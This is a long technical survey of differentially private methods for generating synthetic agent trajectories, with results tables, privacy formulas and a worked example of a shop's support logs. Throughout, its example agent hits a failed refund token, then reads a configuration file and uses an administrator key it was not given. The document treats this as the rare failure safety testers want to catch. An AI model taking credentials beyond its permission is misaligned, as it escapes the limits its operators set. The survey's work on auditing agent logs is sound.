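Amin and colleagues tested the technique on 34,266 film records in JSON, a structured data format that many tool calls also use. Each record had six fields: title, year, cast, genres, a page name and a short synopsis. The public prompt contained only a description of these fields. All the results below use ε = 1 and batches of 255.

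| Method | Temperature | Records generated | Parse rate | Pass schema checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private tokens only | 2 | 94 | 80.6% | 74.2% |
| Public tokens allowed, θ = 0.9 | 2 | 290 | 91.7% | 88.6% |
| Public tokens allowed, θ = 1.5 | 2 | 893 | 95.5% | 93.1% |
| Private tokens only | 2.5 | 138 | 4.9% | 1.5% |
| Public tokens allowed, θ = 0.9 | 2.5 | 357 | 74.1% | 64.0% |
| Public tokens allowed, θ = 1.5 | 2.5 | 1,178 | 79.3% | 72.7% |

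A record fails the schema checks if it has missing or extra fields or values of the wrong type. At temperature 2, the number of records that passed rose from about 70 to about 830.

However, the experiment measured only format. At θ = 1.5, the program usually takes a public token even if the two predictions share only about a quarter of their probability. As a result, much of the content may not reflect the private records. The reported checks also don't compare fields, so a record could pass with 1924 as the year and a synopsis of a film from 1961. Similarly, an artificial trajectory could look up one customer and refund another.

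### Which parts of a tool call are predictable

In the call `refund(order=88213, amount=64, token="support")`, the public model can easily predict the brackets and field names if the public prompt contains the shop's tool definitions. It can probably also copy the order number, because the prompt includes the artificial trajectory, where the number already appears. Repeating an ID correctly may therefore use little or no privacy budget.

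The public model is less likely to predict that the refund will fail because of the token, or that the agent will then open payments.yaml. The budget is better used on these steps, which contain what the tester wants to learn from the logs, than on file contents. A configuration file can run to thousands of tokens, and if the files in a batch differ, the averaged predictions may combine settings that don't belong together.

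In highly structured data, Amin and colleagues found that as few as 20% of tokens had to be private. At that rate, a 20,000-token trajectory would need 4,000 private tokens, and a budget of 100,000 private tokens would cover 25 trajectories instead of five. But if the comparison made each private token use five times as much of the budget, as in the example above, the gain would disappear.

Format errors also matter more in trajectories than in single records. If each of 200 tool calls had a 95.5% chance of parsing and errors were independent, only about one trajectory in 10,000 would have no broken call. The shop can avoid most of these errors by having a program write the brackets and field names and allow only tokens that fit the tool definition, which uses no privacy budget.

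### When most tokens are private

Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2025) had much less success with the technique in *SYNBENCH*, a benchmark that also audits private text generators for leaks. They re-implemented it and tried to generate an artificial version of 5,102 social media posts about drug side effects. None of the published noise and threshold settings produced coherent text, even at a temperature of 1.5, so they lowered the temperature to 0.5. With the same clipping and batch size, the random draw then uses nine times as much of the privacy budget.

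About 90% of the tokens still came from the private predictions, and the budget ran out before there was enough text to represent the dataset. For example, if the batches contained 255 posts, with c = 10, ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula would allow about 80 private tokens per batch, or roughly 90 artificial posts in total. Sun and colleagues conclude that such methods suit only outputs much smaller than the original dataset.

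The posts were a hard case because they averaged 19 tokens, which leaves little room for predictable text, and a dataset of 5,000 can't supply many large batches. With 560,000 Yelp reviews, Amin and colleagues generated 200,000 artificial ones at ε = 10. Agent logs are probably of intermediate difficulty, since tool calls resemble the film records and customers' messages resemble the posts. But a company with only a few thousand trajectories would also struggle to fill large batches.

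### Different trajectories in one batch

Sun and colleagues also ignored the labels on the posts, so each batch could mix different subjects. That may have hurt the results, because every token has to suit the whole batch.

*Clustering and Median Aggregation Improve Differentially Private Inference* (Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of mixing dissimilar reviews in a batch, using Yelp reviews and no limit on privacy loss. MAUVE, which scores how closely two collections of text resemble each other, gave 87.2% for real reviews compared with other real reviews and 13.0% for reviews generated by the 2024 method. A different version of the model and better prompts raised the latter score to 46.0%, and grouping similar reviews into the same batch raised it to 65.0%. The accuracy of a classifier trained on the artificial reviews changed much less, from 89.2% to 89.8% and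 then 91.2%.

The shop could likewise put all trajectories with a permission error into the same batches without weakening the guarantee. This wouldn't be enough for very rare cases, though. If fourteen trajectories of key misuse formed their own batch, with c = 10 and τ = 2, generating a single token would already use an ε of 0.71.

Amin, Avestimehr and colleagues group records without knowing the categories in advance. They take cluster centres from public text, count the private records near each centre, add noise to the counts, and keep only the centres with the highest noisy counts. A small group of unusual failures would probably lose its centre and be grouped with ordinary refunds.

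They also replace the average score with the median, which changes little when one record is removed from a batch of similar ones. This lowers the measured privacy loss, but the loss depends on the data and is known only after the run, so the shop couldn't promise its customers a particular ε beforehand.

### Clipping only the difference from public predictions

A private prediction contains a lot of ordinary knowledge about language. Vinod, Pillutla and Thakurta (2025), in *InvisibleInk*, therefore clip only the difference between each private score and the public score:

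$$\bar z = z_{\text{public}} + \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{clip}_C\left(z_i - z_{\text{public}}\right).$$

Here B is the batch size, and clipping limits each difference to between −C and C. In an example based on hospital discharge summaries, the differences varied about a tenth as much as the scores. A limit of about 1 therefore preserved over 95% of the differences, while clipping the full scores needed a limit of about 8. Smaller limits allow smaller batches with the same level of privacy.

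InvisibleInk also samples only from tokens that the public model ranks highly, plus a few that the private scores could lift into that group. This avoids many nonsense tokens and uses no privacy budget, because the list depends only on public predictions.

At ε = 10, it matched or slightly exceeded the 2024 method's MAUVE scores on the discharge summaries with about an eighth of the computation. It also worked with small batches from which the 2024 method could not produce any text. In these runs, the 2024 method drew only about 25% of its tokens from private predictions, compared with the 90% that Sun and colleagues observed.

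The improvement over using no private data was much smaller. Text from the public model alone scored 68.6%. With batches of 31, InvisibleInk scored 75.0% at ε = 10 and 69.2% at ε = 1, and the second score is well within the margin of error of the public model's. A small privacy budget requires a smaller C, and the output becomes what the public model would have written without the private data. That is better than gibberish, but a tester could mistake a fluent, generic refund trajectory for evidence about the shop's agent.

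Length remains a problem too. InvisibleInk's privacy loss is

$$\rho = \frac{TC^2}{2B^2\tau^2},$$

where T is the maximum number of tokens, including brackets and field names if the model writes them. With C = 1, τ = 1, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, a 20,000-token trajectory needs a batch of about 760 real ones. The shop's 19,000 trajectories would produce 25 artificial ones instead of five. This is a large extrapolation, since Vinod and colleagues generated at most 500 tokens per text. The method also needs access to the model's scores, so the shop would probably have to run an open model itself.

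*Only Pay What You Must Spend* (2026) combines the two ways of saving budget. It uses private documents only when needed, clips only the difference from the public prediction, and falls back on the public token once a query has used up its budget. But the system answers questions from private documents, and a typical answer is much shorter than a trajectory.

EPSVec, a 2026 method, uses no additional privacy budget for each token it generates. According to *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026), EPSVec compares a model's internal activity on private examples with its activity on text the model generated. It clips the differences, adds noise once, and adds the result to the model's activity at every later step. The shop could therefore generate trajectories of any length with the same privacy budget. In Sun and colleagues' comparison, EPSVec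 did best on a set of short biomedical texts but not on most other datasets. A fixed adjustment could plausibly convey the topics and style of the shop's logs, but it seems less suited to conveying an order of events, such as a failed refund followed by a search for another key.

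## Selecting public-model drafts by noisy votes

In Private Evolution, an ordinary language model writes drafts without access to any private data, and the method uses the real trajectories only to choose among the drafts by voting. In DP fine-tuning and private prediction, by contrast, the model that generates the synthetic text has to process the private trajectories.

### One round of voting

McMillan, Talwar and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering*, set out the general procedure:

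1. A public model writes a set of drafts from a prompt that contains nothing private.
2. The model writes variations of each draft, for example by blanking out some words and filling the gaps.
3. A program turns every draft and every private record into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
4. Each private record votes for the draft with the nearest embedding.
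5. The program adds random noise to every draft's vote count, including the counts that are zero.
6. It keeps the drafts with the highest noisy counts, or draws drafts at random in proportion to the counts, and goes back to step 2.

Dana's trajectory adds one vote to one draft in each round, so the noise only has to hide a change of 1, however long her trajectory is. For T rounds, McMillan and colleagues use normally distributed noise with standard deviation

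$$\sigma = \frac{2\sqrt{T\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

With ten rounds, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, σ is about 24 votes, though tighter privacy accounting would lower it. Suppose the shop has 1,000 trajectories and five drafts, and keeps the four with the highest noisy counts.

| Draft | Votes | Noise | Noisy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| A customer returns a lamp and gets a refund | 520 | −11 | 509 |
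| A customer asks where a parcel is | 310 | +30 | 340 |
| The token fails and the agent asks a person | 156 | −19 | 137 |
| The token fails and the agent uses the administrator key | 14 | −27 | −13 |
| A customer asks for a pasta recipe | 0 | +22 | 22 |

The shop keeps the draft about the pasta recipe and discards the one about the misused key, which would happen about a third of the time with this much noise. A real run has many more drafts, which makes the problem worse. Among 2,000 drafts with no votes, the highest noisy count would typically be about 80.

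Generating too many drafts also leaves fewer votes for each one. Tran, Backurs and colleagues (2026) applied the method to tables in *Differentially Private Synthetic Data via APIs 4* and got the best results at ε = 1 when they generated 10 to 20% as many records as the private dataset contained.

The method needs no training because the model only writes and rewrites text. The shop could use a strong commercial model without sending it any customer data. The embedding model has to read the real trajectories, but it can run on the shop's own servers, and only the noisy counts need to leave those servers.

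### What one embedding misses

The vote depends on how well the distance measure captures similarity. McMillan and colleagues used embeddings of 768 numbers for medical abstracts and Reddit posts. For a trajectory of 20,000 tokens, an embedding of the same size has to summarise 200 tool calls. It may well show that the trajectory is about a refund for a lamp, but changing C-4471 to C-4417 in a single call would probably hardly affect it. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) warn in *DP-RFT* that embedding models can rate dissimilar documents as similar, especially long ones.

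A more precise embedding wouldn't necessarily solve this. Every real trajectory has its own customer ID, so a draft that uses one invented ID throughout isn't obviously closer to real trajectories than a draft that mixes two. Votes go to the drafts that most resemble real records, which doesn't ensure that the parts of a draft agree with each other. That consistency has to come from the model that writes the drafts, a program that checks them, or a distance designed to measure it.

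### How often the output has the right format

The most direct evidence on structure comes from Wang, Reis and colleagues (2025), in *Struct-Bench*. They compared Private Evolution with DP fine-tuning on seven datasets, none of which contains tool calls:

- ShareGPT, with 3,000 conversations between people and a chatbot;
- 3,000 sets of reviews and author replies for papers submitted to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference;
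- three tables, with 50,000 census records, 25,000 water-bottle reviews and 25,000 pairs of chatbot conversations;
- two sets written by GPT-4o, with 2,000 product reviews and 2,500 questions about source documents.

For each dataset, Wang and colleagues wrote a context-free grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts have the right format. The main rules for ShareGPT are

$$\text{conversation} \to \text{round}\ \text{round}^{*}, \qquad \text{round} \to \text{query}\ \text{response}.$$

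The star means any number of further rounds. Each query must start with a label for the person, and each response with a label for the chatbot. The parse rate is the share of synthetic samples that follow the grammar.

They also measured whether the synthetic content resembled the real data. Precision is roughly the share of synthetic samples whose embedding is close to that of a real sample, and recall is roughly the share of real samples that have a synthetic one nearby. Other measures compare query lengths, the similarity between each query and its response, and the accuracy of a classifier trained on the synthetic data.

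| Method (ε = 4 where private) | Model | ShareGPT parse rate | ShareGPT precision | ShareGPT recall | Paper reviews parse rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only, no private data | GPT-2 | 3% | 64% | 31% | 9% |
| Prompt only, no private data | GPT-4o | 87% | 72% | 26% | 17% |
| Fine-tuning without privacy | GPT-2 | 53% | 76% | 66% | 0% |
| The same, with instructions | GPT-2 | 59% | 80% | 54% | 9% |
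| DP fine-tuning | GPT-2 | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| The same, with instructions | GPT-2 | 55% | 77% | 31% | 8% |
| Private Evolution | GPT-2 | 57% | 78% | 33% | 10% |
| Private Evolution | GPT-4o | 86% | 81% | 15% | 19% |

The gap between DP fine-tuning's 0% parse rate and Private Evolution's 86% reflects the models used as well as the methods. Private Evolution used GPT-4o, which reached 87% with no private data, so its ability to follow a prompt explains the high parse rate. DP fine-tuning used GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. When both methods used GPT-2 with the same instructions, they scored 57% and 55%. With the larger Llama 2, DP fine-tuning with instructions did slightly better. Even without privacy noise, GPT-2 produced no valid samples on six of the seven datasets unless it had instructions, so noise can't be the only reason DP fine-tuning scored 0%.

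The votes did change the content of GPT-4o's output. Precision on ShareGPT rose from 72% to 81%, but recall fell from 26% to 15%, so the synthetic conversations resembled real ones more closely but covered fewer kinds of them. A topic classifier's accuracy hardly changed, at 39% compared with 38%. The loss of recall is a bad sign for a tester who wants to find unusual failures.

No method reached 20% on the paper reviews, which branch because one paper has several reviewers and each review can start its own discussion. A single agent's trajectory is mostly a straight sequence, but it branches if the agent delegates parts of the task to other agents.

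On the other five datasets, GPT-4o followed the format every time, with or without votes. These records are in JSON, so this is encouraging for individual tool calls. But recall was at most 9%, and the votes did not always help. They raised accuracy in predicting water-bottle ratings from 55% to 61%, but lowered accuracy on the product reviews from 60% to 54%.

Wang and colleagues state that δ = 0, but a method that adds normally distributed noise can't provide that, so the exact privacy guarantee behind these results is unclear.

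### Repairing drafts without using more budget

Wang and colleagues then tried to improve Private Evolution on ShareGPT, using Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. The parse rate was below 60% for every ε up to 4 and only about 63% without noise, so the privacy guarantee was not the main obstacle.

In their first repair, the language model finds and rewrites drafts that break the format, either before or after the vote. Both versions raised the parse rate by more than 20 points, and reformatting after the vote worked better.

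But reformatting can distort a draft's meaning. If a draft reads "How are you? I'm fine. Thanks." with no labels, the model may assign the first two sentences to the person and "Thanks" to the chatbot, so the person answers their own question. If this happens before the vote, the votes from real conversations may go to another draft that makes sense but has the wrong format. If it happens after the last vote, the real data can no longer influence the result. In the detailed comparison, reformatting after the vote gave a higher parse rate but lower scores for content.

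A similar mistake could ruin the refund test. Suppose an unlabelled draft contains "This token can't issue refunds. Use the administrator key." The first sentence is meant to be the tool's error message and the second the agent's decision. If the repair puts both in the tool result, the agent appears to have permission to use the key.

The second fix addresses the narrow range of topics. Filling in blanks tends to preserve a draft's meaning, since a conversation that still contains "cloudy" and "rainy" will probably still be about the weather. Wang and colleagues therefore varied only the queries and had the model write new responses. This improved precision, recall and the parse rate. Keeping the responses and regenerating the queries did not improve recall, because a response largely determines its query.

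With both repairs, the parse rate reached up to 94%. For the shop, the second repair would vary Dana's request and have a public model write the rest of the trajectory. This could make the customers more varied, but the agent's behaviour would come from the public model. If that model always asks for approval after a token error, regeneration would remove the misuse from every draft that contained it.

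### Why a grammar can't match identifiers

A trajectory can pass a grammar check even if it refunds the wrong customer. Context-free rules can require an ID in the first result and another in the next call, but they can't require the two IDs to match when the IDs can be arbitrary strings.

This is because a program that checks text against such a grammar uses a stack as its memory, and it can remove only the most recently added item. If it stores C-4471 one character at a time, the 1 ends up on top. To compare this with a second C-4471, it needs the C first, but the C is at the bottom. It could check for the reversed string, 1744-C, but not for a second C-4471.

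The pumping lemma, a standard theorem, makes this precise. For every context-free grammar there is a number p such that any valid text of at least p characters divides into five parts, uvxyz, with these properties:

- v and y aren't both empty;
- vxy has at most p characters;
- repeating v and y the same number of times, or deleting both, always gives another valid text.

Suppose some grammar accepted exactly the texts w#w, in which the same string w appears on both sides of a separator. One such text is

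$$0^p1^p\,\#\,0^p1^p.$$

If v and y are both on the same side of the separator, deleting them makes the two sides different lengths. If either contains the separator, deleting them leaves no separator. Otherwise, v is on the left and y is on the right. Since vxy is short, v contains only 1s from the end of the first copy, and y contains only 0s from the start of the second. Deleting them changes the number of 1s on the left or 0s on the right, so the copies no longer match. Therefore, no context-free grammar can describe exactly these strings.

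Real identifiers often have a fixed length, in which case a grammar can get around the theorem by listing a separate rule for each possible identifier. That takes 10,000 rules for IDs like C-4471, but about 7 × 10³⁵ for keys of 20 random letters and digits.

Wang and colleagues considered context-sensitive grammars, which can express such relations, but decided that they would take too much work to write. They instead use embeddings to measure how similar related passages are, but this could easily miss a swapped digit. An ordinary program can do much better by storing the ID from the first result and comparing it with the ID in every later call. This check is still needed when the parse rate is high.

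### Comparing records field by field

*SelPE* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) changed both the vote and the distance to use Private Evolution with as few as 20 private records per class. With 100 records and 2,000 drafts, the average draft gets 0.05 votes, which the noise would completely hide.

SelPE therefore releases only a few choices instead of a count for every draft. It works as follows:

1. A model describes an imagined record in free text, then writes it in the required format. A program blocks any token that would break the format.
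2. The private records are in separate batches. For each batch, SelPE calculates an average for every field.
3. Each batch chooses one draft at random, with drafts closer to its average more likely.
4. SelPE pairs each chosen draft with the draft least like it. Both go into the prompt for the next round, one as an example to follow and the other as a contrast.

The distance compares text with text and numbers with numbers, then adds up the differences. If g is this distance, μ the average of a batch and εₜ the budget for the round, the probability of choosing draft s is

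$$\Pr[s] \propto e^{-\varepsilon_t g(\mu,s)}.$$

This is the exponential mechanism again, but the exponent's denominator lacks the usual factor of 2, which accounts for normalizing the probabilities. The formula as written therefore guarantees only 2εₜ-differential privacy. If the experiments used this formula, the results labelled ε = 2 actually have ε = 4.

Zhu and colleagues tested the method on hospital triage notes with seven fields. They trained two classifiers on the synthetic notes and tested them on real ones. Guessing would score 50 and perfect ranking would score 100. One classifier treated each note as plain text, while the other also used the separate fields.

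| Method, labelled ε = 2 | Text classifier | Field-based classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Aug-PE, a version of Private Evolution for text | 50.06 | 51.29 |
| SelPE | 62.44 | 59.65 |
| SelPE without the field-by-field distance | 62.38 | 55.13 |
| SelPE without contrasting examples | 59.19 | 51.93 |

Removing the field-by-field distance barely changed the text classifier's score but lowered the other classifier's by 4.5 points. A plain-text evaluation of trajectories could miss similar damage. About 92% of SelPE's notes had all the required fields in readable form, compared with 55% for Aug-PE. But the classifiers were still not very accurate, and another method, WASP, scored higher on the text classifier, at 68.02.

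Tran and colleagues provide stronger evidence that votes can capture relations between fields, though only in tables. They made a dataset in which each row's label depends on whether the row has an odd or even number of positive values. Changing the sign of any one value changes the label, so a method that ignores any column can do no better than guessing. At ε = 1 with five columns, all the established methods they tested performed at chance. Private Evolution with a distance over the whole row scored about 0.8, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

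The shop could use the same idea by having a program record important relations as fields for each trajectory: whether the token failed, which credential the agent used, whether it asked for approval, and whether the customer ID stayed the same. A draft with a mismatched ID would then be farther from most real trajectories. Dana's trajectory would still cast only one vote, so the extra fields wouldn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

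This is more promising than a single embedding, but both SelPE and Tran and colleagues compare records that have a fixed set of fields. It's less clear how to compare a trajectory of 200 calls with one of 30. A short list of fields also has to include whatever the tester cares about, so it may miss failures nobody anticipated.

### Training on similarity scores

Private Evolution never changes the public model, which limits how closely the drafts can resemble data unfamiliar to that model. In DP-RFT, Xu and colleagues also keep the private text out of the generator, but they train the generator by reinforcement learning, using noisy similarity scores as the reward.

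For a draft d and n private records x₁ to xₙ, the reward is

$$R(d) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n}\min(\text{sim}(d,x_j),c) + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2c^2s)\right).$$

Here sim is the similarity of two embeddings, c is a cap, and s is the number of drafts in the batch. One private record contributes to every draft's score, not just the nearest draft's, so the noise must grow with the square root of s.

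A model can earn high rewards without writing useful text. Xu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate how well each draft followed its prompt, and set the reward to 0 if the rating was too low. When they removed this check for medical abstracts, the drafts' average similarity to the private data rose from 0.47 to 0.56, but a model trained on the synthetic abstracts predicted real text less accurately.

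Two of their datasets are useful here because the documents are fairly long: chats with an average of 2,799 tokens and meeting transcripts with 2,857. They trained GPT-2 on synthetic versions of each and measured how often it predicted the next token of real text correctly. At ε = 1, the results were:

| Training data for GPT-2 | Chats | Meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts from the untrained generator | 33.0% | 24.0% |
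| Aug-PE | 43.5% | 34.0% |
| DP-RFT | 45.0% | 33.4% |
| Real text, with DP training | 47.1% | 42.1% |

Xu and colleagues say DP-RFT outperforms Aug-PE on every dataset and at every privacy level, but it did not on the meetings at ε = 1. Both methods clearly improved on the untrained generator. However, next-token accuracy doesn't show whether a speaker's later statements agree with earlier ones, and even these documents are only a seventh as long as a 20,000-token trajectory.

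Because the reward averages similarity over all real trajectories, it also favours typical drafts. Suppose a draft about key misuse has a similarity of 0.8 to fourteen real trajectories and 0.3 to the other 986. Its average is 0.307, while an ordinary refund draft with a similarity of 0.5 to every trajectory averages 0.5. Training would push the generator towards the ordinary refund. Xu and colleagues' results may reflect this problem, since Aug-PE matched the overall distribution of chats better even though its individual chats were less similar to real ones.

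The shop could add its own checks to the reward, such as giving a draft 0 if an ID changes between calls or the support token unexpectedly works. This could train the generator to write consistent trajectories, which a vote among finished drafts can't do. The checks would have to be thorough, because the generator might learn to avoid mismatched IDs by writing trajectories with only one tool call.

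### Steering towards noisy averages

Pang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use private comparison only once in *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation*. They embed the private documents, group them with a DP clustering method, and release a noisy centre for each group, after which every step is post-processing.

To turn a centre back into text, Pang and colleagues use a diffusion language model, which starts with a row of blanks and fills in many tokens at once. At each step, the program samples several versions and picks the one whose embedding is closest to the centre. It then blanks out tokens that contribute little to the match or to which the model assigns low probability, and repeats until no blanks remain.

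They generated 2,000 medical abstracts at ε = 1 and trained a small model on them to predict the next token of real abstracts. Guided Diffusion reached 32.7% accuracy, compared with 25.5% for DP fine-tuning and 22.2% for Private Evolution with the same diffusion model. Training on the real abstracts without privacy gave 34.6%. The comparison somewhat disadvantages Private Evolution, which ran for only four rounds. Its original implementation, with a version of GPT-2, reached 27.9%. On recent conference reviews, Guided Diffusion and DP fine-tuning performed about equally when using one of the two diffusion models.

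This may be the least suitable of these methods for complete trajectories. A centre is the average embedding of many documents in one cluster, so it can't contain a particular order of calls, and the whole text has to match it. The method might work better for short parts, such as Dana's opening message, which a public model could then use to start a trajectory.

### What the votes can learn

A larger privacy budget seems to help Private Evolution very little. Pang and colleagues report that removing the noise raised its accuracy on medical abstracts only from 27.9% to 28.6%. In Wang and colleagues' study with Llama 3, recall stayed at about 35% at every privacy level. Much of the method's weakness seems to come from which drafts the public model proposes and how the method selects them.

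McMillan and colleagues show how selection can lose a large group even without noise. Suppose 70% of the trajectories are ordinary refunds and 30% are failed ones, and the shop wants three synthetic trajectories. It starts with two ordinary drafts and one failed one, which is about the right mix, then writes two variations of each. The four ordinary variations split 70% of the votes and get 17.5% each, while the two failed ones split 30% and get 15% each. If the shop keeps the three with the most votes, all three are ordinary refunds.

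Drawing drafts in proportion to their votes doesn't reliably keep groups from disappearing. Over many rounds, one draw will eventually contain only ordinary refunds by chance. The other groups may then never return, because variations of an ordinary refund may always be ordinary refunds.

To prevent this, McMillan and colleagues developed GAPE, which selects drafts by location as well as vote count, favoring sets in which every group of votes has a draft nearby. They prove that this preserves well-separated groups under certain conditions, including that each group has at least √n records, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. In experiments with GPT-2, GAPE was competitive with Aug-PE overall and had higher recall at larger ε.

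The shop has 19,000 trajectories, so √n is about 138, and its fourteen cases of key misuse are far below the size at which survival is guaranteed. Pooling logs helps slowly because √n grows with the pool. If a failure happens once in 100,000 trajectories, the pool needs ten billion trajectories before the number of cases reaches √n. This condition is sufficient, so smaller groups may survive in practice, but the shop can't infer from it that they will.

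The public model also has to be able to write drafts that are closer to the real data. McMillan and colleagues describe a case in which every variation is further from the real data than the current draft, even though several changes together would bring it closer. The process then keeps the current draft and stalls. Something similar could happen if the public model refuses to write an agent that misuses a key, because voting can't select a behavior that appears in none of the drafts, however many real trajectories contain it.

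A tester could add a hand-written misuse draft at the start, provided they wrote it without consulting the private logs. Drafts could also come from a simulator instead of a language model. Tran and colleagues point out that earlier versions of Private Evolution used simulators to create images. The shop could record drafts from an agent working in an invented shop and use the private votes only to decide which of those trajectories resemble its own. The software running the invented shop would keep customer IDs and orders consistent.

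## Publishing noisy tool-use statistics and generating from them

Private Evolution has to compare each real trajectory with complete drafts. More simply, the shop could count how often its agents use each tool, which call follows which, how many calls a task takes and how often a tool returns an error, then add noise to the counts. A program and a public model can then write any number of trajectories to match the noisy counts. Only the counting uses private data, so the rest is post-processing.

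If the released counts cover only a public list of tools, they can't contain the administrator key, even if the key appears in every trajectory. This is an advantage over every method that produces text. But a few thousand numbers record very little of what happened in the trajectories.

### Counting which call follows which

Suppose the agent has 40 tools and the shop has 10,000 trajectories of 50 calls each. Fifty calls is a realistic length for some agents. *AgentLogs* (Richards, Horikawa and colleagues, 2026) covers 635,886 sessions of coding agents on GitHub, and the sessions with logs average 45.6 tool calls.

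A trajectory of 50 calls has 49 transitions from one call to the next, and there are 40 × 40 = 1,600 possible pairs of tools. If the shop added up the transitions, an agent that repeated the same transition 49 times could change a single count by 49. Noise large enough to hide that change would have a standard deviation of about 260, while the average count would be only 306.

The shop can do better by scaling each trajectory's contribution. Let xᵢ be the list of 1,600 pair counts from trajectory i. The shop divides the list by its length, adds up the results, and adds normally distributed noise to every entry:

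$$\tilde c = \sum_i \frac{x_i}{\lVert x_i\rVert} + \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I), \qquad \sigma = \frac{\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

Each trajectory now adds a list with Euclidean length 1, however repetitive the trajectory is. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the classical formula for the Gaussian mechanism gives a noise standard deviation σ of about 5.3, which is slightly more noise than necessary. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the classical formula gives 5.7, while the exact calibration that Chakraborty and Gupta use gives 4.68.

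If all 49 transitions in a trajectory are different, each adds 1/7 to its pair, for a total of 7. The 10,000 trajectories then add 70,000, or about 44 per pair if they use the pairs evenly. The same calculation for shorter and longer sequences gives:

| What the shop counts | Number of counts | Average count | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single tools | 40 | 1,500 | 5.3 |
| Pairs | 1,600 | 44 | 5.3 |
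| Triples | 64,000 | 1.1 | 5.3 |
| Sequences of four | 2,560,000 | 0.03 | 5.3 |

The pair counts are usable, since an average transition has a probability of 2.5% and the noise would typically move it by about 0.3 percentage points. The triple counts are mostly noise. Even if no agent produced any of the 64,000 triples, about 1,500 of them would have noisy counts more than two standard deviations above zero, and a generator that used these counts would produce nonsensical call sequences.

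Each row in the table uses the whole privacy budget. If the shop publishes the first three together, each trajectory's combined list has length √3, and the noise rises to about 9.2. More data helps because the noise stays the same as the counts grow. With as many trajectories as *AgentLogs* has sessions, the average count per triple would be about 69.

Scaling makes the published table give too much weight to what happens in short tasks, and more data does not correct this. A trajectory with nine different transitions adds 1/3 for each, more than twice as much as one with 49.

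### When a few tools do most of the work

Real agents use some tools much more than others. In *AgentLogs*, file operations made up 39.9% of calls and shell commands 37.4%. *IDE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, charts transitions between tools but omits many infrequent ones for readability. The omitted transitions often come from rarely used tools or from failures that produced malformed calls. The noise added for differential privacy would hide many of the same transitions, including some that a safety tester may want.

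Suppose 8 of the shop's 40 tools account for 90% of calls, and the agent picks each call independently. Triples of those 8 tools have an average count of about 95, well above the noise, while pairs of the other 32 average about 0.6, far below it. The common triples therefore tend to survive the noise and the rare pairs tend not to, though individual counts can differ from these averages.

The shop could therefore keep a triple only if its noisy count is above 21, which is four standard deviations of the noise, and use pairs otherwise. Noise alone would push only about two of 64,000 empty triples above that threshold.

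Repetition makes rare transitions even harder to detect. If an agent alternates between editing a file and running a test 48 times and then makes one unusual transition, scaling reduces that transition's contribution to about 0.03, a fifth of what it would be in a varied trajectory. Counting each pair at most once per trajectory would raise the contribution to 0.58, but the table would no longer show how often agents repeat themselves.

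### The same method for location data

Researchers have for years used noisy transition counts to generate artificial routes of people and vehicles. According to *Private Continuous-Time Synthetic Trajectory Generation via Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (Gu, Chien and Greenewald, 2025), most private methods divide a map into a grid, compute noisy counts, and fit a Markov chain, a model in which the next step depends only on the last one or few steps.

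Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) faced the same trade-off between pairs and triples in *PrivTrace*. They argue that an earlier system, AdaTrace, loses too much information by relying mainly on pairs of grid squares, while another, DPT, adds too much noise by using longer sequences. PrivTrace counts both pairs and triples, and chooses between them at each step of a new route. It consistently did better than the earlier systems. In practice, the added noise began to outweigh the added information somewhere between triples and sequences of four. PrivTrace's long routes were less accurate than its short ones, which is a bad sign for trajectories of 50 calls.

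Triples may work better for location data than for tool calls because people can only move to nearby places, so most triples never occur. *Risk-aware Road-network Trajectory Synthesis under Local Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a public road map to limit which road can come next. The shop could use its tool definitions to limit which tool can come next. For example, an agent can't fetch an order before it has a customer ID. If only 10 tools can sensibly follow each tool, 4,000 triples remain and their average count rises to about 17.

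In *Differentially Private Data-Driven Markov Chain Modeling*, Benvenuti, Fallin and colleagues (2026) report less than 2% error in the long-run share of time spent in each state, at ε = 3.73, on taxi trips and school grades. But their guarantee covers only a single transition, and they intend it for data that doesn't follow individuals over time. Replacing one 50-call trajectory changes up to 49 transitions, so under basic composition the ε for the whole trajectory would be about 183.

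Process mining, which studies business procedures through logs of activities, also has private versions of these statistics. *TraVaS* (2022) describes earlier releases of "directly-follows" relations, which are the same as a table of tool pairs. *Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models* (2025) explains that leading work instead focuses on how often each complete sequence of activities occurs. Counting complete sequences can work if thousands of insurance claims go through the same six steps, but with 40 tools and 50 calls there are about 10⁸⁰ possible sequences, so nearly every trajectory would have a count of 1.

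### Writing a trajectory from the counts

With a noisy pair table, the shop can generate a trajectory as follows:

1. A program picks a task type, such as a refund, using noisy counts of task types.
2. It picks the first call, then repeatedly picks the next one using the pair table, until it reaches a marker for the end. The shop adds start and end markers to each real trajectory before counting, as PrivTrace does.
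3. A public model writes the customer's messages, the arguments and the tool results to fit the sequence.
4. Another program checks the format and makes the identifiers match.

The sequence can easily be wrong even if the pair table is accurate. In the refund case, the agent calls the refund tool, reads the configuration file, and may call the refund tool again with the administrator key. The pair table contains "refund, then read file" and "read file, then refund". The program may therefore produce the second refund in a trajectory where the first one succeeded, even though the agent would then have no reason to look for another credential.

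Recording whether each call succeeded would help, because "refund failed" and "refund succeeded" would become separate entries. But this turns 40 tools into 80 entries and 1,600 pairs into 6,400, so the average count per pair falls from 44 to about 11. The entries could also record credentials, but each addition spreads the same trajectories over more counts.

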